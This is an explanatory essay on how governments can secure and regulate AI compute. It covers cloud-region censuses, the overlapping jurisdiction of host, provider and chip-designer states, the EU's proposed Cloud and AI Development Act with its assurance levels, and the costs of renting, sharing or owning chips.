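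Unlike a startup, a government can make rules for providers, but most of the duties described so far apply to sites or companies that its own courts can reach. Its power over the chips it rents therefore depends on where they are and who owns the provider. Chile, for example, can order a data centre in Santiago to report its energy use, but if Chilean ministries rent chips in Virginia, it would have to negotiate for the figures like any other customer.

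### Where governments can reach the chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) is a first attempt to map the AI chips that anyone can rent from a public cloud. It lists every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres named after a nearby city, that six companies (AWS, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) offered as of October 2023. For each region, it records which of five Nvidia chips a customer could select, based on the companies' websites and customer interfaces. It also draws on interviews with ten experts, three of them from the cloud companies.

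Lehdonvirta and colleagues found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered AI chips. They sorted the world's countries by the best chip on offer in each.

| Group | Best chips on offer | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (2020) or H100, suited to training models | 17 | United States, China, Japan, France, India |
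| Compute South | V100 (2017), better suited to running finished models | 13 | Brazil, Malaysia, South Africa, Switzerland |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | Norway, Finland, the Philippines, most poor countries |

A government in the Compute North could require developers to have their data and algorithms audited before they train a model within its borders, which would affect every country where the model is later sold. A government in the Compute South could mainly decide which finished models run locally. A government in the Compute Desert has neither option, though a rich country can build its own machines or use its diplomatic influence.

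The census records which types of chip each region has but not how many, and none of the experts would say how many chips a region held. China had more regions with AI chips than the United States (27 against 22), but eight of the nine regions with H100s were American and the other was Dutch. The count also leaves out Google's TPUs, neoclouds and public supercomputers. Finland is in the Compute Desert even though it hosts LUMI, a European public supercomputer in Kajaani with 11,912 AMD chips. Norway is also in the Compute Desert, yet it already requires data-centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

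The other countries may not get training chips by waiting. Some of the experts explained that few customers train large models, and those who do can send the work to another continent with little loss of performance, so a provider gains by concentrating its best chips in a few places. Distance matters more for running a finished model, because users notice the delay when the server is far away.

The Oxford team repeated the census in 2025 and added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 with chips for training and nine with chips suited only to running models. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI chips, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. Providers had offered V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru in 2023,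 so the researchers may have stopped counting the oldest chips, or the providers may have retired them.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has adopted the method to help governments plan. Its *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges that the method still cannot measure the quantity of compute. The method also misses neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, which matter more every year. The 2023 census recorded nothing newer than an Nvidia V100 in Indonesia, but INF Tech later used 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips there through a local data centre.

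### Territory, ownership and the origin of the chip

The 2025 Oxford paper breaks "compute sovereignty" into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, where the provider is from, and where the chip's designer is from. The governments of the host country, the provider's home country and the chip designer's home country each have a different kind of power.

The government of the territory where a data centre is located can send inspectors, tax the site, cut off its electricity or seize the machines. The provider's home government can give orders to the company wherever its data centres are. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, for instance, American law-enforcement agencies can obtain a warrant for data that an American company holds abroad. China's National Intelligence Law may apply overseas in a similar way. The chip designer's government can refuse an export licence, but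 that gives it no access to data. It has little hold over chips already delivered, though an operator that needs newer ones has to stay on good terms with it.

American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with AI chips in 2025, about two-thirds, while the United States hosted only 26, about a fifth, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*. At least 61 of the American-run regions were therefore outside the United States. The EU hosted 27 regions, but European companies ran only six, so non-European companies must have run at least 21 of the regions in the EU.

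Malaysian, Chinese and American rules can conflict when a government rents chips. Suppose Malaysia's health ministry rents 400 H100s in Johor to train a model on patient records, and the cloud company's parent is in Hangzhou. Malaysia forbids the company to pass the records to anyone abroad, but Chinese intelligence asks the parent for them, so the company cannot obey both countries. Meanwhile, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses the company any more American chips because its parent is Chinese, and neither Malaysia nor China can get it those chips.

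The chips' origin seems to have mattered most in the dispute over Megaspeed. Although the American blacklist is not Malaysian law, Malaysia's investment authority quickly acted on it, probably because the country's data centres need American chips.

A government that rents from a domestic provider can still be subject to foreign law, because each country where the provider does business has some legal power over it. ICLE's *Build AI, Don't Block Access* (2026) argues that "legal sovereignty is not legal immunity", citing a Canadian court order that the French company OVH received for data it held in Europe.

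### The European Union's proposed answer

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission published the *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a proposed regulation that would bring more data centres to the EU and use public contracts to favour providers under European control.

The proposal aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years, from about 12 gigawatts in 2025 to 36. Every member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months. The state would issue one basic permit for the whole zone and decide on any further permits within 12 months of a complete application. It would also have to stop companies from reserving land or power there merely to speculate or shut out rivals.

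The Commission would monitor the EU's computing capacity, customer demand and the gap between them. The article on monitoring does not specify a unit of measurement or itself require providers to report anything. The Commission could take figures for installed power from the existing energy database, but that data is incomplete and does not separate AI chips from ordinary servers. As drafted, the monitoring might help the Commission decide where to encourage building, but it would not let a security agency identify who could train a large model.

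The Act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set out the criteria. Each level keeps the criteria of the level below and adds more.

| Level | Which providers qualify | Main conditions | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any with a legal base in the EU, including subsidiaries of foreign companies | Equipment and customer data stay in the EU unless the public body asks otherwise | The provider |
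| 2 | The same, with safeguards against a foreign owner or government | Staff and technical support in the EU; customers' data never train foreign AI systems | Independent auditor |
| 3 | Those under EU control, or from a country the Commission has approved | Staff are EU citizens | Independent auditor |
| 4 | Those under EU control, without exception | "High" cybersecurity certificate; no foreign control over how the software develops | Independent auditor |

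Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that a level 4 provider must itself keep effective control of all its software components. The law firm William Fry thinks the CLOUD Act prevents an American company from qualifying for level 3 on its own. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that about a fifth of public-sector work is expected to need level 2, and the Mondaq version of the article gives the Commission's working assumption for level 4 as around 1%.

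Level 2 will probably cause the most argument, because an American-owned provider must show that it has prevented the US government from reaching customers' data. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, a provider served with a warrant can hand over only unreadable files. But a chip normally has to work on decrypted data, so a ministry that trains a model on rented chips would also need hardware that shields the data from the provider during processing.

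From level 2 upwards, a European provider would have to separate itself legally and technically from any subsidiary abroad, which might have helped OVH in Canada. But the annex excludes hardware at every level, so a level 4 provider could run entirely on Nvidia chips, and Washington could then decide whether it could expand. The Commission had little choice, since banning American chips would have left almost no AI service that could qualify.

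### What public bodies would have to buy

Within a year of the Act's entry into force, each member state would have to assess which public activities matter for public order, such as defence, policing and parts of health care, and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. All other public bodies would use level 1. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* notes that member states remain responsible for the assessments, though the draft lets the Commission set a different level if it finds a state's choice inadequate. An agency whose service doesn't meet the required level would have up to 12 months to switch.

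A buyer could depart from these rules if no recognised service met its needs, if a similar tender in the past year had drawn no suitable bids, or if the cost would be disproportionate. The draft does not define "disproportionate", so a finance ministry that dislikes the rules may use this exception freely.

For innovative cloud and AI services, buyers would also have to give credit for European technology, but that credit could not be the deciding factor in awarding the contract. Member states would aim to make at least a quarter of their cloud and AI purchases from innovative small firms. Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments voluntarily, and the Commission could later make them compulsory.

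The rules would cover AI services that run on a provider's machines, but not the models themselves. A justice ministry with level 3 work could therefore use an American model if a European-controlled company hosted it. The American developer would have to agree to give that company a copy of the weights, which the leading laboratories guard closely, so the ministry might have to use an open model.

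The proposal is now with the Parliament and the Council, which do not appear to have agreed on a text. ICLE, writing just before publication, gave the last quarter of 2027 as the target for adoption. If the legislators meet that target, most of the rules would apply from around the start of 2029, and some agencies would not finish moving until 2030.

### Who would pay for sovereignty

Supporters point to Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies. The Commission says three foreign companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, and the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. It worries about espionage and coercion, since a foreign government could threaten an embargo during a trade dispute. A group of 25 European cloud executives, backed by France, wanted the Act to go further and reserve part of public purchasing for European companies.

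American companies have offered their own remedy. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes Amazon's €7.8 billion European Sovereign Cloud, which is meant to keep data and operations in Europe. But Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, which surveys such products from five American companies, found that they give customers more control over infrastructure and data but often change the form of their dependence without reducing it. For example, a country that builds its national AI service on Nvidia's software would find it expensive to switch to another chip, according to CIO Dive's report on the study.

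*Programmable Sovereignty* makes a more modest case for European capacity, based on bargaining power. It argues that countries need only a small pool of their own computing power, enough to make their dependence reversible. Without that pool, whoever controls the chips can disregard a country's rules when it matters most.

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE) argues that a rule excluding foreign providers would mainly hurt European users. It relies on a SemiAnalysis ranking of how well AI clouds work in practice. In April 2026, only three companies headquartered in the EU were in the top three tiers, and the best of them, Nebius, came out of the breakup of the Russian company Yandex. ICLE expects shortages of chips, memory and packaging to last through at least 2027, and says large buyers had already reserved most of the good capacity. In its view, foreign providers would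 easily find other customers, while European users would have to use slower or less reliable clusters.

SemiAnalysis estimates that training a large language model costs about 15% more on a third-tier cluster than on a second-tier one at the same hourly price, because more paid time is wasted. For an agency that rents 1,000 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour each, that would add about $3.1 million to a $20.6 million bill. If losing the service would cost the agency $60 million, the extra expense is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above about 5%. A defence ministry could reasonably judge its risk to be that high, but an agency that translates old planning records probably could not.

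The June proposal is milder than the rule ICLE feared. It leaves most private companies alone, which weakens ICLE's most serious warning, that European businesses could lose access to models such as Claude and Gemini. It also lets public bodies argue that the cost of complying is disproportionate. The premise of a shortage through 2027 has looked less certain since unsold servers appeared on the market in November. ICLE's argument still applies to the few public bodies that need both the highest assurance and the best AI, probably including intelligence and defence agencies.

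The Commission's purchasing shows how hard such cases can be to judge. In April 2026 it chose four suppliers for cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. Three satisfied the Commission that no one outside the EU could block their service. The fourth, which works through a joint venture between the French company Thales and Google Cloud, received a lower grade, and European cloud companies complained of "sovereignty washing". ICLE objects that only one of the four appears in the top three tiers of the SemiAnalysis ranking, but the contract was for general cloud platforms, and a supplier can run a payroll system without being able to train a frontier model.

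CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* calls for rules more proportionate to the risk. How proportionate they are will depend largely on the national assessments. If cautious officials put half of public work at level 3, the Act would come close to the exclusion that ICLE opposed.

### Renting, sharing or owning

A government that needs AI chips has roughly four choices.

| Choice | Cost | Speed | Control | Exposure to another state |
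|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from a foreign provider | Market rent, with the widest choice of sellers | Days, if chips are free | Contract, plus local law if the chips are in the country | Provider's home law and chip export rules |
| Rent from a domestic provider | Market rent, perhaps with a subsidy | Days to months | Contract and full authority over the company | Chip export rules, and foreign law if the provider works abroad |
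| Join a shared public facility | Share of building costs, or a fee | Years to build, weeks or months to get time on it | A vote among the partners | Host country's law and chip export rules |
| Own the chips | Full purchase price, building and staff | Six months to two years | Complete, while the machines last | Export rules for new chips and parts |

In September 2025, Britain's defence ministry announced a £400 million contract with a foreign provider, Google Cloud. The system can run in Britain without an internet connection, so Google could not switch it off remotely. The ministry will still depend on Google for updates and repairs, and a dispute could leave the ministry with ageing software within a year or two. For less sensitive work, an ordinary rental is faster and leaves the provider with the risk that the chips lose value.

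India's subsidised compute scheme, which the government decided to expand in February 2026, has relied on domestic cloud providers. Indian courts have authority over these providers, but most of the chips come from Nvidia. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, which the United States has since dropped, India would have faced a national chip quota regardless of how many of its providers were Indian.

Sharing appeals to countries that could not afford a large machine alone. The EU paid about half the cost of JUPITER, a supercomputer with some 24,000 Nvidia chips that opened in Germany in September 2025. If a frontier AI project involves three or more member states, the proposed Act would have the EU at least match the computing time they give it, as far as the EU's share of the public machines allows.

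The Act would also set up a EuroCloud Federation, through which public bodies could lend one another spare capacity at cost. The Commission expects membership to cost around €75,000 in the early years, falling to about €30,000 as more members join. Renting four H100s for a year costs roughly €75,000, so even a small agency could recover the fee quickly if other members had chips to spare. A body could lend only hardware that it owned, directly or through a company it controlled, and little would be available in an emergency that affected all the members at once.

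The Commission could also buy jointly for many authorities. It expects a 2% fee to cover costs of about €6 million a year, which implies annual purchases of about €300 million. That would help it negotiate with a small European cloud company, but it would carry less weight with CoreWeave, which earned more than that every two weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

Owning chips gives a government the most control, but it means a long wait. Britain announced its Isambard-AI supercomputer in September 2023 and opened it in July 2025. It cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which works out to about £41,000 per chip, including the rest of the facility. Whether owning costs less than renting depends mainly on how much of the time the chips are in use. Ministries tend to have uneven demand, but they can lend idle chips to universities.

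Owning chips may at first leave Brazil more exposed to US control than renting them. Brazil has pledged $4 billion for AI, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide*, and is one of the five countries where the November 2026 rule requires a US licence unless the buyer is American. A purchase for the state's own data centre would need a licence, but an American hyperscaler could bring the same chips to São Paulo without one and rent them to a ministry. Once the state's own chips have arrived, though, they are much harder for the US to take away than rented ones.

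Most of these choices are theoretical for poor countries. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87% of the world's cloud exports, and that low-income countries bought almost none of those US exports in 2023. TechRepublic describes a private project, led by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, to build five data centres in Africa for $500 million, which would meet only a fraction of demand. A regional facility that several governments pay for and supervise seems more realistic than a national one, though each member would have to trust the host country not to cut off its access.

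Most governments with a choice would benefit from combining renting with a small reserve of their own chips. Suppose a ministry rents 500 B300s at $7.19 an hour, or about $31 million a year, and needs a tenth of them for services that must not stop. Seven eight-chip servers would give it 56 chips for about $4.4 million, a seventh of one year's rent, plus the cost of power and staff. It could use them for ordinary work until a provider or a foreign government cut off the rented chips. The ministry would also have to keep a model on those servers that it could run without the developer's permission. If the essential services relied on a model that only an American company could run, a cutoff would stop them even though the ministry owned the chips.
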